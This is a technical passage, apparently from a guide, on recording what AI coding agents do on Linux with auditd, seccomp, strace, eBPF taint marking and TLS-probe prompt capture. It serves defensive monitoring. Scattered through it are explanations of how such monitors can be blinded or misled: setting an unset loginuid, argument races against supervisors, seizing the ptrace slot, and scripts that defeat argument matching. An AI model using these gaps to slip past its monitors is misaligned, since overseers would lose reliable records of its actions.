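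type=CWD msg=audit(1791360000.447:8902): cwd="/home/ana"
type=PATH msg=audit(1791360000.447:8902): item=0 name="data.csv" inode=917533 dev=08:02 ... nametype=NORMAL

type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791360000.451:8903): ... syscall=257 success=yes exit=4 a0=ffffff9c a1=7f3a90c42110 a2=80241 a3=1b6 items=2 ... key="agent-open"
type=CWD msg=audit(1791360000.451:8903): cwd="/home/ana"
type=PATH msg=audit(1791360000.451:8903): item=0 name="/home/ana" inode=917504 dev=08:02 ... nametype=PARENT
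type=PATH msg=audit(1791360000.451:8903): item=1 name="out.csv" inode=917540 dev=08:02 ... nametype=CREATE

type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791360000.463:8904): ... syscall=42 success=yes exit=0 a0=5 a1=7ffc2b1e7a40 a2=10 items=0 ... key="agent-net"
type=SOCKADDR msg=audit(1791360000.463:8904): saddr=020001BBCB0071070000000000000000
```

Auditd writes each event over several lines, and records from different processes can be interleaved in the file. The parentheses after `audit` contain the time, in seconds since 1970, and a serial number. All the records of one system call share both values, so the five lines marked 8841 belong to one event. The `ausearch` tool groups records this way automatically, and with `-i` also translates the numbers into names.

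The SYSCALL record identifies the process and the users it runs for, and lists the call's number, its result and its first four arguments in hexadecimal. For `openat`, `a0=ffffff9c` means that the file name is relative to the working directory, as Elastic explains in a worked example. `a1` is only the memory address of the file name. The name is in the PATH record, and the CWD record gives the directory needed to complete it.

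PATH records also show whether the script created out.csv or erased an old file, which the plain list of calls did not. Here `nametype=CREATE` shows that the file is new. For an existing file, the value would have been `NORMAL`.

The EXECVE record contains the whole command line. OpenBMC's *auditsc.c*, a copy of the kernel's audit code, limits a single EXECVE message to 7,500 characters, and longer command lines continue in further records. The audit system doesn't record environment variables, so API keys stored in them stay out of the log, but it does record keys typed on the command line.

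The string in the SOCKADDR record is the raw address structure. `0200` stands for IPv4, `01BB` is port 443 and `CB007107` is 203.0.113.7. The audit system counts any negative result as a failure, so it would record a non-blocking connection as `success=no exit=-115`. A rule with `-F success=1` would not match it. osquery reports such attempts separately as "in progress".

### The login identifier

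The `auid` field contains the user ID that a person logged in with. The login software sets it, every child process inherits it, and it stays the same when a process changes user. In a sample record from osquery's documentation, `curl google.com` runs with `uid` 0, the administrator, but `auid` 1000, the person who logged in. If ana's agent ran a command with `sudo`, the rules above would still match it, whereas rules on `uid=1001` would not.

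A service that systemd starts at boot isn't started from a login session, so its `auid` is unset. The kernel stores this as -1 and prints it as 4294967295. Docker containers usually have an unset `auid` too, even when a logged-in user typed `docker run`, because that command asks a background service to start the container. Podman normally starts containers from the user's session, so they keep the user's `auid`.

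Of the example rules, only the credentials watch would therefore record anything for an agent that runs as a service or in Docker. Rules on `uid` can replace the others if the agent has its own user ID on the host. They're of little use for a container whose processes run as root on the host, because many other services also run as root.

Alternatively, a launcher can write 1001 to `/proc/self/loginuid` before it starts the agent. The kernel lets a process with an unset identifier do this without special privileges, but changing an existing identifier requires the CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL privilege. It is better for the launcher to set the identifier, because an agent that starts without one could choose its own. The option `--loginuid-immutable` prevents even privileged processes from changing the identifier later, but according to Ubuntu's manual page it can cause trouble in some containers.

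Even when `auid` is set, it identifies an account rather than an agent. Commands from two agents in one login session are recorded with the same `auid` and session number (`ses`), and so are any commands ana types in that session herself.

### When the queue fills up

Four settings determine what the kernel does when records arrive faster than auditd can take them.

| Setting | Option | Kernel default | Effect |
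|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | `-b` | 64 records | The number of records that may wait for auditd. 0 removes the limit |
| Waiting time | `--backlog_wait_time` | 60 seconds | How long a process sleeps when it has a record to add and the queue is over its limit |
| Failure mode | `-f` | 1 | What follows a lost record: nothing (0), a message in the kernel log (1) or a deliberate crash of the whole machine (2) |
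| Rate limit | `-r` | 0, meaning none | The number of records per second above which the kernel drops the rest |

The queue limit applies to records rather than events. Opening an existing file produces about five records, including two short ones that the sample omits, so the default queue holds roughly a dozen opens. Starting Python can involve more opens than that. A limit of 8192, which is common in distributed rule files, allows about 1,600 opens.

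When the audit queue is over its limit, the kernel makes the calling process wait while kauditd catches up, whereas a full eBPF ring buffer loses the event. An agent that opens files very quickly will therefore slow down before any of its events go unrecorded. The kernel never makes auditd itself wait, because auditd has to empty the queue. Moore's kernel patch, *audit: rework audit_log_start()*, made this exemption explicit.

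The waiting time is easy to misconfigure. Elastic describes the common setting of 60000 as milliseconds, but Faith's code treats it as clock ticks. The two are the same on a kernel that runs at 1,000 ticks a second, but at 250 ticks a second, an agent's command could hang for four minutes instead of one.

If the time runs out, the kernel drops the record, adds one to its lost-event counter and applies the failure mode. Ubuntu's manual page suggests that secure environments will probably want mode 2. Red Hat's *VMcore analysis on "Kernel panic"* reproduces the log of a machine that crashed in this mode after losing a single record, when its queue held 8,193 records against a limit of 8,192. On a machine that runs agents in mode 2, any agent can crash the host with a busy enough loop, so the mode makes sense only where a gap in the record is worse than an outage. Mode 1 is better for most operators,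 if somebody watches the counter.

The failure mode covers only errors in the kernel's audit system. Separate settings in `auditd.conf` control how the daemon handles its own errors, such as a full disk, as Grubb (2013) explained on the audit mailing list.

`auditctl -s` prints the counter as `lost`, along with the total time that processes have spent waiting for the queue. If the waiting time is rising while `lost` is still zero, the queue is already too small or auditd too slow. But a `lost` value of zero doesn't prove that the log is complete, because kauditd can discard records without counting them while auditd is stopped.

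### Locking the rules

The last line of the example, `-e 2`, locks the configuration until the next reboot. While it is locked, the kernel rejects any attempt to add or delete rules or change the settings in the table, even by the administrator, and records the attempt. The line has to come last because any rule after it would fail to load. Every later correction to the rules requires a reboot, which matters little on disposable virtual machines but can be a nuisance on a shared server.

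The lock does not protect auditd or its files. Faith's code lets the running daemon unregister itself while the configuration is locked, so an intruder with administrator rights can stop it and edit the log. They can also change the rules file on disk and wait for the next reboot. The lock is still useful because it stops an intruder from quietly deleting the one rule that would record them while everything else appears normal.

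### Choosing between auditd and eBPF

The audit system is already in nearly every distribution's kernel, and compliance auditors are familiar with it. Its rules refer to system calls, which change far less than the internal functions that some eBPF monitors use. According to *audit.rules(7)*, the kernel and system programs emit some events, such as logins, without any rule because regulations require those events. Other parts of the kernel, including seccomp, write to the same log.

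osquery offers a small piece of evidence about maintenance. It can collect process and connection events through either system, but its developers have deprecated the eBPF version and plan to remove it in osquery 6.0.0, while the audit version stays. That is one project's decision about its own code, and the tools in the previous section show that other developers maintain eBPF monitors successfully.

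The main drawback of the audit system is how much it logs. Elastic notes that a single `rename` call produces eight messages. In a stress test on a Raspberry Pi 4, Bansal and colleagues generated more than 2 MB of log in 50 milliseconds with a program that only repeated one trivial system call as fast as possible. They also lost events when auditing real-time workloads.

An auditd rule can match a file, a directory or a program, but it can't search for text in a command line. It can match a connection's address family, such as IPv4, but not its address or port, so an operator can't exclude an agent's constant traffic to its model provider. An eBPF program can check the address and port before it writes anything. The kernel also checks auditd's system-call rules on every system call by every program, so each rule slows the whole machine slightly. Rules restricted to a file or directory add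 less delay because the kernel checks them only for file operations.

Byte counts are also awkward to record, because a rule on `write` would record only a descriptor number, as the bpftrace script did, and would make the log far larger.

Auditd is weakest at recording containers. The kernel's audit code accepts auditd and `auditctl` only from the host's own process and user namespaces, so a container can't run its own audit daemon. The host's auditd receives the containers' events, but the records don't include a container name or cgroup, and rules can't select by either. A collector can look up a process's cgroup in `/proc`, but only while the process is running. The records give paths as they appear inside the container, so only the device and inode numbers distinguish one container's `/work/data.csv` from another's.

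For agents that run directly on a host under their own account, the audit system is probably enough to record programs, connections and access to a few sensitive files. If the log grows too large, the general `openat` rule is the first to drop or to narrow with `dir=`. eBPF is the better choice for agents in containers, or where the operator needs every open and the number of bytes moved.

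## What can seccomp log, trace or hand to a supervisor?

Kernel developers created seccomp to restrict programs, and its uses for recording came later. The original strict mode leaves a process only the system calls `read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`. In Linux 3.5, Will Drewry added filters, which allow or deny each system call (pchaigno, 2019, *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf*). A filter can also make the kernel log a call, stop the process for a tracer, or pass the call to a supervisor process.

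### What a filter can see

A seccomp filter is a program in classic BPF, the language of the original packet filter. The kernel runs it on a short description of each system call. According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, the description contains the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call and six argument values. The filter has no maps or helper functions, so it can't look up a cgroup or keep information from one call to the next.

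The arguments are raw register values. When report.py opens data.csv, the second argument of `openat` is the memory address of the file name. A filter can't read memory, so it can detect the call but can't identify the file. It can read the flags, which are a plain number, and so distinguish opening for reading from opening for writing. It can't do this for `openat2`, which takes its flags from a structure in memory. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 system calls in Linux 6.14, or 69% of the total, take at least one memory address as an argument. In 96 of these calls, an address leads to a file name or file handle, and in 8 to a socket address.

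By design, seccomp filters cannot follow pointers. If they could, a program could pass a harmless file name and swap in another after the filter checked it but before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filters avoid this kind of attack because they evaluate only the argument values themselves.

A process installs a filter on itself, and its children inherit it. The filter also survives `execve`, so a harness can fork, install the filter in the child and then start the agent's command. A process cannot attach a filter to another process that is already running. Installation requires either the CAP_SYS_ADMIN privilege or the `no_new_privs` setting, which stops programs such as `sudo` from gaining privileges. A harness without administrator rights can therefore install a filter by setting `no_new_privs`, but the agent's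 `sudo` commands will stop working.

### When several filters apply

An agent's process may have one filter from its container runtime and another from its harness. The kernel runs every filter, newest first, and applies the result with the highest precedence. The table lists the possible results from highest to lowest precedence, without their common prefix `SECCOMP_RET_`.

| Result | What the kernel does | If no observer is present |
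|---|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS`, then `KILL_THREAD` | Ends the process or thread without running the call | No observer needed |
| `TRAP` | Refuses the call and sends the thread a signal | No observer needed |
| `ERRNO` | Refuses the call with an error code that the filter chooses | No observer needed |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Holds the call until a supervisor replies | The call fails with ENOSYS, "function not implemented" |
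| `TRACE` | Stops the process before the call so that a tracer can inspect it | The call fails with ENOSYS |
| `LOG` | Writes an audit record, then runs the call | The call runs anyway |
| `ALLOW` | Runs the call | No observer needed |

When filters return different results, `LOG` takes precedence only over `ALLOW`. If the harness's filter returns `LOG` for `connect` and the container's filter returns `ERRNO`, the kernel refuses the call and the `LOG` result produces no record. For the kernel to log the refusal, the program that installs the refusing filter should set `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_LOG`. `errno` must also be in `/proc/sys/kernel/seccomp/actions_logged`, the administrator's list of results that the kernel may log. *seccomp(2)* describes another way to get a record for processes that the audit system is already auditing, but setting the flag is safer.

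### Logging report.py's connection

The following filter, adapted from the example in *seccomp(2)*, logs `connect` and allows other ordinary calls.

```c
struct sock_filter filter[] = {
    /* [0] load the architecture */
    BPF_STMT(BPF_LD | BPF_W | BPF_ABS, offsetof(struct seccomp_data, arch)),
    /* [1] not 64-bit x86: go to [5] */
    BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JEQ | BPF_K, AUDIT_ARCH_X86_64, 0, 3),
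    /* [2] load the system call number */
    BPF_STMT(BPF_LD | BPF_W | BPF_ABS, offsetof(struct seccomp_data, nr)),
    /* [3] number from the alternative x32 convention: go to [5] */
    BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JGE | BPF_K, 0x40000000, 1, 0),
    /* [4] connect: go to [5]; anything else: go to [6] */
    BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JEQ | BPF_K, SYS_connect, 0, 1),
    /* [5] log the call and run it */
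    BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, SECCOMP_RET_LOG),
    /* [6] run the call */
    BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW),
};
```

Steps 1 and 3 catch programs that use different system call numbers, such as 32-bit programs. The filter logs every call these programs make, but such programs are rare on a modern machine.

When report.py calls `connect`, the kernel runs the filter, puts a record into the audit queue and carries on with the call. It doesn't have to switch to another process first. The record looks roughly like this, with invented numbers:

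```
type=SECCOMP msg=audit(1791360000.463:9120): auid=1001 uid=1001 gid=1001 ses=12 ... pid=4127 comm="python3" exe="/usr/bin/python3.13" sig=0 arch=c000003e syscall=42 compat=0 ip=0x7f3a915279d4 code=0x7ffc0000
```

Call 42 is `connect`, and the code at the end means `LOG`. The `ip` field is the address of the instruction that made the call. For most programs that address is in the C library, so it reveals little. The record omits the call's six argument values, even though the filter could read them.

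| Detail of the connection | seccomp `LOG` | auditd rule | bpftrace script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process ID | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User and program | Yes | Yes | Not as written, but easy to add |
| Parent process | No | Yes | Not as written, but easy to add |
| Remote address and port | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it succeeded | No, because the kernel writes the record before the call runs | Yes | Yes |

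A `connect` record doesn't necessarily mean that a program used the network, because programs also use `connect` for Unix sockets, which link processes on the same machine. pchaigno traced a build of the Linux kernel and found a few `connect` calls, all to Unix sockets. An agent that compiled the kernel would therefore produce a few of these records without contacting another machine.

Logging `socket` instead would solve that problem. Its first argument is a number giving the address type, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6, so a filter can pick out network sockets. The filter should compare only the lower 32 bits of that argument. The kernel ignores the upper 32 bits for this call, but the filter receives all 64, so a stray upper bit would make a full comparison fail.

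The Linux kernel documentation recommends `LOG` to developers who want to learn which system calls their application needs. `LOG` also suits calls an agent should rarely make, such as loading a kernel module, because the call alone is reason to investigate. It is a poor substitute for auditd when the operator needs to know what an agent opened or contacted.

### Stopping the process for a tracer

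`TRACE` can supply the missing details. It relies on `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use to stop another process and inspect its memory and registers. The tracer attaches to the process and asks for seccomp events. When the filter returns `TRACE`, the kernel stops the process before the call runs and notifies the tracer, which can then read the file name or address from the process's memory. The kernel writes no record of its own, so the tracer must save any details that will be needed later.

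The tracer can change the call or skip it before restarting the process. It can also ask for another stop at the end of the call to read the return value. According to *ptrace(2)*, since Linux 4.8 seccomp checks the call again after the tracer has handled it, and treats a `TRACE` result from this second check as `ALLOW`. A tracer therefore can't turn a permitted call into one that the filters forbid. The Linux kernel documentation still warns that seccomp doesn't repeat the check.

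Tracers existed long before seccomp filters, and their main weakness is speed. An ordinary tracer stops the process twice for every system call, and each stop requires a switch to the tracer and back. `strace`, the standard Linux tool for printing a program's system calls, stopped the process for every call even when the user wanted to see only one kind, then discarded most of the results.

Since version 5.3, released in 2019, `strace` can install a seccomp filter that returns `TRACE` for the selected calls and `ALLOW` for the rest. A selected call still causes two stops, but the others cause none. In pchaigno's test, listing the `connect` calls of a kernel build took about half as long with the filter as without it, and the build ran only slightly slower than normal. The gain depends on how many calls the user selects, so a build with very few `connect` calls is a favourable case. For report.py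 the command would be:

```
strace -f --seccomp-bpf -e trace=execve,openat,connect -o trace.txt python3 report.py
```

The last lines of trace.txt would resemble these:

```
4127 openat(AT_FDCWD, "data.csv", O_RDONLY|O_CLOEXEC) = 3
4127 openat(AT_FDCWD, "out.csv", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC|O_CLOEXEC, 0666) = 4
4127 connect(5, {sa_family=AF_INET, sin_port=htons(443), sin_addr=inet_addr("203.0.113.7")}, 16) = 0
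```

The filter requires `-f`, the option that makes `strace` follow child processes. Children inherit the filter, and without a tracer the calls it selects would fail with ENOSYS (Chaignon and Chen, 2019, *Introduce seccomp-assisted syscall filtering*). When `strace` starts a command itself, it also tells the kernel to kill the traced processes if `strace` exits, so the agent's command ends if `strace` crashes. The filter doesn't work with `-p`, which traces a process that is already running.

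The faster mode also misses an attempted call if another filter returns a result that outranks `TRACE`, such as `ERRNO`, according to *strace(1)*. Ordinary tracing would show the refused call, because on current kernels its first stop comes before the seccomp check.

A process can have only one tracer at a time, so a coding agent running under `strace -f` can't use a debugger on its own programs. Houssel and colleagues point out that a malicious process can also take the only tracer position first, which prevents a monitor from attaching. They consider `ptrace` inefficient but say it is the only way to capture system calls in places such as serverless containers, where the customer has no access to the host. pchaigno advises against `strace` on production systems even with the filter, because it still stops the process at every selected call. `strace` is better suited to examining a single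 agent run in a test environment.

### Handing the call to a supervisor

`USER_NOTIF`, available since Linux 5.0, passes selected calls to a supervisor, an ordinary process that decides what should happen to them. Its original purpose was to let a container manager perform operations that a container lacks the privileges for, such as mounting a disk. The manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* sets out the procedure, which for report.py's connection would go as follows:

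1. The launcher installs the filter with a flag that makes the kernel return a listening file descriptor. It sends this descriptor to the supervisor over a Unix socket and then starts Python.
2. The script calls `connect`. The filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep before the call runs.
3. The supervisor reads a notification from the descriptor. It contains the thread's ID, a unique number for the notification and the same data that the filter saw.
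4. The supervisor opens `/proc/4127/mem`, reads the 16 bytes to which the second argument points, and finds 203.0.113.7 and port 443.
5. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the notification is still valid. The process may have died and another may have taken its number, or a signal may have interrupted the call.
6. The supervisor saves its record and replies. It can tell the kernel to run the call (since Linux 5.5), or supply a return value itself, in which case the kernel doesn't run the call.

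Each selected call requires a switch to the supervisor and another back, about half as many switches as `strace` needs. The kernel keeps no record of the exchange. If the supervisor tells the kernel to run the call, the supervisor isn't notified when the call ends, so its record lacks the result. The record can also contain duplicates, because a signal may interrupt a waiting call, and the supervisor gets a new notification when the kernel restarts it. A newer option, `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_WAIT_KILLABLE_RECV`, prevents this once the supervisor has received the notification, by letting only fatal signals interrupt the call until the supervisor replies.

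If the supervisor exits, every later call that the filter selects fails with ENOSYS. An agent whose supervisor has crashed could no longer connect to anything, although its other calls would still work. A thread can have only one filter with a listening descriptor, so a harness can't add a supervisor if the container runtime has already installed one.

### Why a supervisor can't enforce policy

*seccomp_unotify(2)* says that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions", which rules out having the supervisor check each address and allow only the approved ones. Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added the warning after a report from Jann Horn of Google.

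The supervisor reads the address from the program's memory and tells the kernel to continue, and the kernel then reads the same memory again. Between the two reads, another thread of the program can change the address, so the kernel may connect to one the supervisor didn't approve. According to the manual, a supervisor may therefore reply "continue" only where the kernel or another security mechanism would block the call if its arguments became unsafe.

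A supervisor that only records has the same weakness, so its log may contain an address that the program never contacted. `strace` can also log the wrong address, because it too reads arguments from memory before the call runs. This is unlikely to matter for an ordinary script such as report.py, but an attacker could cause it on purpose.

The supervisor can avoid the race for file opens by opening the file itself and placing the descriptor in the program's table, which Linux has permitted since version 5.9. The kernel then uses the supervisor's copy of the name, and the supervisor learns the result. But the supervisor must apply the agent's working directory and permissions correctly. If it has more privileges than the agent and gets this wrong, it could hand over a file the agent has no right to read.

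### Seccomp in coding agents' sandboxes

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses seccomp in its Linux sandbox. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version that blocked network calls with seccomp and restricted file access with Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process limit its own file access. By default, the sandbox now uses bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program in separate namespaces, and keeps Landlock as a fallback. *linux sandbox*, the notes that accompany the sandbox's source code, states that the default mode also sets `no_new_privs` and installs a seccomp network filter. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex runs with network access off by default.

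These documents describe the sandbox as a way to limit the agent, so an operator shouldn't rely on its filter for records. A refused system call normally appears in the audit log only if the program that installed the filter asked for logging.

The filter can also hide attempts from other monitors. The kernel runs seccomp before the audit system starts recording a call and before the call's entry tracepoint fires. If a filter refuses `connect`, an auditd rule for `connect` records nothing, and neither does the bpftrace script, which needs the entry tracepoint. The exit tracepoint still fires, so an eBPF program attached there can record the error code, though not the address.

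The simplest way to check what a particular sandbox records is to attempt a connection from inside it and then run `ausearch -m SECCOMP` on the host. If nothing appears, the harness's log of the failed command may be the only evidence that an agent tried to connect.

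## How are kernel events tied to an agent and its instructions?

A kernel event identifies a process, but not the agent or prompt behind it. If PID 4127 connects to 203.0.113.7, the event doesn't show that the process belongs to ana's agent or which of the model's replies caused it to run. A monitor can often identify the agent exactly, mostly by keeping track of processes, but linking the process to a reply usually involves some guesswork.

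### Following an agent's descendants

A monitor can find an agent's commands by starting from the harness and following process creation. An eBPF monitor keeps a map of tracked PIDs, which at first contains only the harness's PID. One eBPF program runs at each fork and adds the child's PID if its parent's is in the map. The child keeps its PID when it calls `execve`, so the entry stays valid. Another program deletes the entry when the process exits. The programs that record files and connections look up the current PID and ignore any process that isn't in the map.

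The monitor has to record a process's parent at the moment of the fork, because the parent may exit immediately afterward. Scripts routinely start a child and exit to leave a program running in the background. The kernel then assigns the orphan a new parent, often systemd. If the monitor looked up the parent a second later, the program would appear unrelated to the agent. A monitor that starts after the harness can read the existing process tree from `/proc`, but it can't link orphans that have already changed parents back to the agent.

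The kernel also reuses PIDs. It assigns them in increasing order and returns to the low numbers when it reaches a limit. That limit is traditionally 32,768, and an agent that compiles a lot of software can reach it in a day. Many current distributions raise it to about four million. If the monitor misses an exit and leaves PID 4127 in its map, it will attribute any later, unrelated process with that PID to the agent. A PID in a stored log can also refer to more than one process, so a safe identifier combines the PID with the process's start time.

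An eBPF program can avoid relying on numeric identifiers by using task-local storage, which attaches data to the kernel's own entry for a process. The kernel deletes the data along with the entry. *ContractWarden* (2026), which describes a system for blocking agents' actions in the kernel, cites this automatic deletion as the advantage over numeric identifiers, which get reused.

Containers make it harder to match kernel events to the harness's log, because a process has one PID inside its container and another on the host. The harness gets the container PID, but a host monitor normally records the host PID, so an investigator has to translate between them.

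All this assumes the operator knows which process is the harness. Employees may run unregistered agents on company computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested ways to find them and reports that two sets of behavioural rules each wrongly flagged 4 of 9 harmless test runs. The false alarms included look-alike programs and an ordinary `npm install`, which installs JavaScript packages. A detector that identified the AI service behind each program made no mistakes on the same small test, but it can't find an agent that reaches its model through an unknown relay.

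### One container for each session

A cgroup ID is often a simpler label than a list of PIDs, because processes keep it after their parent exits and it works for processes that started before the monitor did. However, it doesn't distinguish between two agents that share a container, because their events carry the same ID.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran each agent session in its own container and traced its processes with a separate copy of `strace`. They tested this setup in ten runs of three simultaneous sessions, each of which put its own tag into its command lines, file names and written data. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried a tag from the wrong session, and a separate check of each process's cgroup gave the same result. The workloads were simple scripts, and `strace` follows only the descendants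 of the process it starts with, so the result mainly confirms that the setup worked as designed.

King and colleagues say their method doesn't cover three kinds of agents: those that run directly on a shared host without a wrapper, those that were already running when the monitor attached, and those built into code editors or desktop applications. They also leave open how to link events to individual tool calls within a session.

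An operator who can modify the harness can solve that last problem fairly directly, by having the harness create a new cgroup for each command and log the cgroup's ID next to the tool call. Every process the command starts can then be traced to that tool call, even if it keeps running in the background for an hour. This doesn't work for tools that run inside the harness, such as a built-in file reader, because the harness itself makes those system calls. Subagents that share one process are also hard to separate.

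### When another process does the work

An agent can also have work done by a process it didn't start, as happens with `docker run`. It can add a job to cron, send a query to a database or have a build server compile something. The processes that do the work descend from a background service and usually belong to a different cgroup. The agent's part of the record may show only a connection to a Unix socket and a few hundred bytes of data. To follow the request further, the operator needs the service's own log or a monitor that can interpret requests to it.

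An agent can also influence other processes through files. If report.py writes a configuration file and a system service reads it an hour later, the agent has influenced the service without contacting it. A list of the agent's descendants wouldn't include the service.

### How Agent-Warden marks processes and files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe an eBPF monitor that follows influence through files. Every process and ordinary file has a mark that is either 0 or 1. The agent starts at 1 and everything else at 0. Four rules spread the mark:

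| Event | Effect on marks |
|---|---|
| A process forks | The child receives its parent's mark |
| A process successfully writes to a file | The file receives the process's mark |
| A process successfully reads a file | The process receives the file's mark |
| A child process exits | The parent receives the child's mark |

All four have the same form. If an event leads from a source *s* to a destination *d*, the new mark of the destination is

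*m<sub>d</sub>* ← *m<sub>d</sub>* OR *m<sub>s</sub>*.

Cui and colleagues also write this as an equation for the whole machine. They put all the marks into a row vector τ, and represent the event at time *t* by a matrix *C*<sup>(t)</sup> that has a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. Then

τ<sup>(t+1)</sup> = τ<sup>(t)</sup> OR (τ<sup>(t)</sup> ⊗ *C*<sup>(t)</sup>),

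where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with AND in place of "times" and OR in place of "plus". Agent-Warden never builds this matrix, since each event changes at most one mark.

A process keeps its mark when it calls `execve`, and so does a file after a rename, since the file's mark is attached to its inode rather than its name. Agent-Warden checks the results of reads and writes through return-side hooks, so a failed write or one that transfers no bytes doesn't spread the mark.

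Their test case shows why all four rules are necessary. The PIDs are the ones they use:

| Event | Newly marked |
|---|---|
| The agent (1001) starts agent_task.sh (1002) | agent_task.sh |
| agent_task.sh writes intermediate_config.tmp | The file |
| agent_task.sh starts `mv` (1003), which renames the file to target_cpuinfo | `mv`; the file keeps its mark |
| file_monitor.sh (1005), an unrelated script on the host, starts `cat` (1004) | Nothing |
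| `cat` reads target_cpuinfo | `cat` |
| `cat` exits | file_monitor.sh |

The exit rule matters for `file_monitor.sh`, which never opened the file itself. Without the rule, the trail would end at `cat`, and anything the script did with the contents would look unrelated to the agent. The rule seems redundant for the agent's own commands, because their parents already have the mark.

Cui and colleagues ran the same workload with Langfuse, a platform that records traces from inside agent applications. The Langfuse trace contained the agent's own steps but not the independent script's read of the file. Langfuse can connect separate programs if they pass a trace identifier along, but an ordinary file doesn't carry one. In the same tests, a background service tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished its main work, and Agent-Warden still linked the attempt to the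 agent.

### Two ways to store the marks

Agent-Warden has two interchangeable designs. Warden-Hash keeps the marks in a hash map, keyed by PID for processes. It works on kernels without local storage, but it must delete old entries and handle reused PIDs itself. All processor cores share the map, which can slow them down when many processes start at once. Warden-Local attaches each mark to the kernel's entry for the process or file, and the kernel removes the mark when it deletes that entry. All the threads of a process share one mark.

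Cui and colleagues ran the file test 30 times with each design on both an x86-64 machine and an ARM64 machine, and all 120 runs produced the full expected chain. They chose the chain in advance and checked the graphs by hand, so the result shows that the rules work consistently, but not how many unrelated processes Agent-Warden would mark on a busy computer.

To measure the overhead, they ran 1,000 cycles of process creation, file access and renaming with and without the monitor, and compared the running times. On x86-64, the hash map added 0.2% and local storage added 1.1%, although individual rounds varied by more than that. On ARM64, both added 3.5%. Local storage makes cleanup more reliable, but it wasn't faster than the hash map in these tests.

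### The mark spreads too far

The rules are deliberately cautious and, as Cui and colleagues admit, produce false links. When a marked child exits, its parent receives the mark even if it never used the child's output. Orphaned processes make this worse because their new parent may be systemd, and the exit rule can then link the agent's influence to systemd instead of the process that started the orphan. If systemd received the mark, the fork rule would pass it to every service systemd started afterwards, and the mark would soon be of little use for tracing the agent's influence. Cui and colleagues leave this case for future work.

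Shared files can have a similar effect. If ana's agent changes one line of a Makefile, every later build that reads the Makefile becomes marked, as do the files the build writes and the programs that read those files. No rule clears a mark from a running process or an existing file. A mark therefore means that the agent may have influenced the process or file, which is useful for deciding where to look but is weak evidence that the agent's data reached it.

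Marks can also disappear too early because Warden-Local attaches a file's mark to the in-memory copy of its inode. The mark is lost if the kernel drops that copy to free memory or the machine restarts. Agent-Warden also can't follow some kinds of file access or most communication between processes.

One bit can't distinguish two agents or tell a secret from a harmless file. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each process, file or connection with the sources that have influenced it. This allows rules such as "data read from .env must not reach the network", where `.env` is a file that often contains passwords and keys. Labels can still spread too widely if the monitor assumes that a program passes on everything it reads.

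### Reading prompts at the TLS library

None of these marks contains the instruction the agent was following. The prompts and replies pass through the machine when the harness exchanges them with the model provider, but TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides them from the kernel.

AgentSight gets around this by reading the text inside the harness process, at the functions that encrypt and decrypt it. It does so as follows:

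1. The harness puts the prompt into a request and calls `SSL_write`, a function of OpenSSL and compatible libraries. The arguments include the address and length of the unencrypted text.
2. A uprobe, a hook on a function in a user program, triggers an eBPF program that copies the text. The library then encrypts it and sends it as usual.
3. When the reply arrives, the harness calls `SSL_read`. The decrypted text is available only when this function returns, so the eBPF program has to read the buffer at that point.
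4. The collector joins the pieces together, because model providers often stream a reply a few words at a time.

This requires no change to the harness, so it also works with closed-source agents, but it depends on finding the right functions. Many programs load OpenSSL as a separate file, where the functions are easy to locate. Claude Code and Node.js instead have the library built into their own program files. According to AgentSight's current documentation, by Zheng and colleagues, the `record` command can find these programs automatically, but attaching to a running Claude Code process requires the path to its program file.

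Intercepting TLS traffic doesn't work for every agent. AgentSight's documentation says that the tool can't trace the code editor Cursor through eBPF, because Cursor's TLS code is hard to locate and its messages aren't in the format AgentSight expects. AgentSight reads Cursor's own session files instead, which are only as accurate as what Cursor writes in them. Programs written in Go normally use Go's own TLS code, which has no `SSL_write` function to probe. If the harness runs on a different machine and sends commands over SSH, the model's replies never pass through the machine that executes the commands.

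The captured text is also sensitive. It includes whatever the user typed and any source code the agent sent to the model, and the request headers often contain the key to the user's account with the provider. By default, AgentSight saves all this in a database in the current directory. If that directory is the repository the agent is working on, the agent could find the recording or commit it to version control. An operator should store the database elsewhere, restrict who can read it and delete it on a schedule.

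### Linking a reply to the commands that follow

Zheng and colleagues use three signals to link a model's reply to kernel events. The event must come from a process descended from the agent, it must follow the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and its arguments should match something in the reply, such as a file name, command or web address.

Suppose the model replies with an instruction to run `python3 report.py`, and 200 milliseconds later a child of the harness calls `execve` with those two words. The text, timing and process lineage all match, so the link is very probably right. The script's later open of `data.csv` is harder to link directly to the reply. If the reply never mentioned that file, there is no text to match, and Python may take long enough to start that the open falls outside the time window. Lineage still connects the open to the command, and through it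 to the reply.

Timing is the weakest signal. Many harnesses ask the user to approve a command before running it, and approval usually takes longer than the half-second window. A harness may also check for updates or save its state just after a reply arrives, which would put unrelated events inside the window. If it runs several tool calls at once, events from all of them fall into the same window.

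Argument matching helps, but common names such as README.md can match by accident. A script that builds a file name at run time may not match, and an attacker could write such a script on purpose.

Zheng and colleagues claim that these signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". That is too strong, because two events can happen close together without one causing the other, and elsewhere in the paper they call the same step heuristic linking. They also don't report how often the links were correct. It would be fairly easy to measure this with a modified harness that labels each command with its tool call. Until somebody does, the links are best treated as likely explanations.

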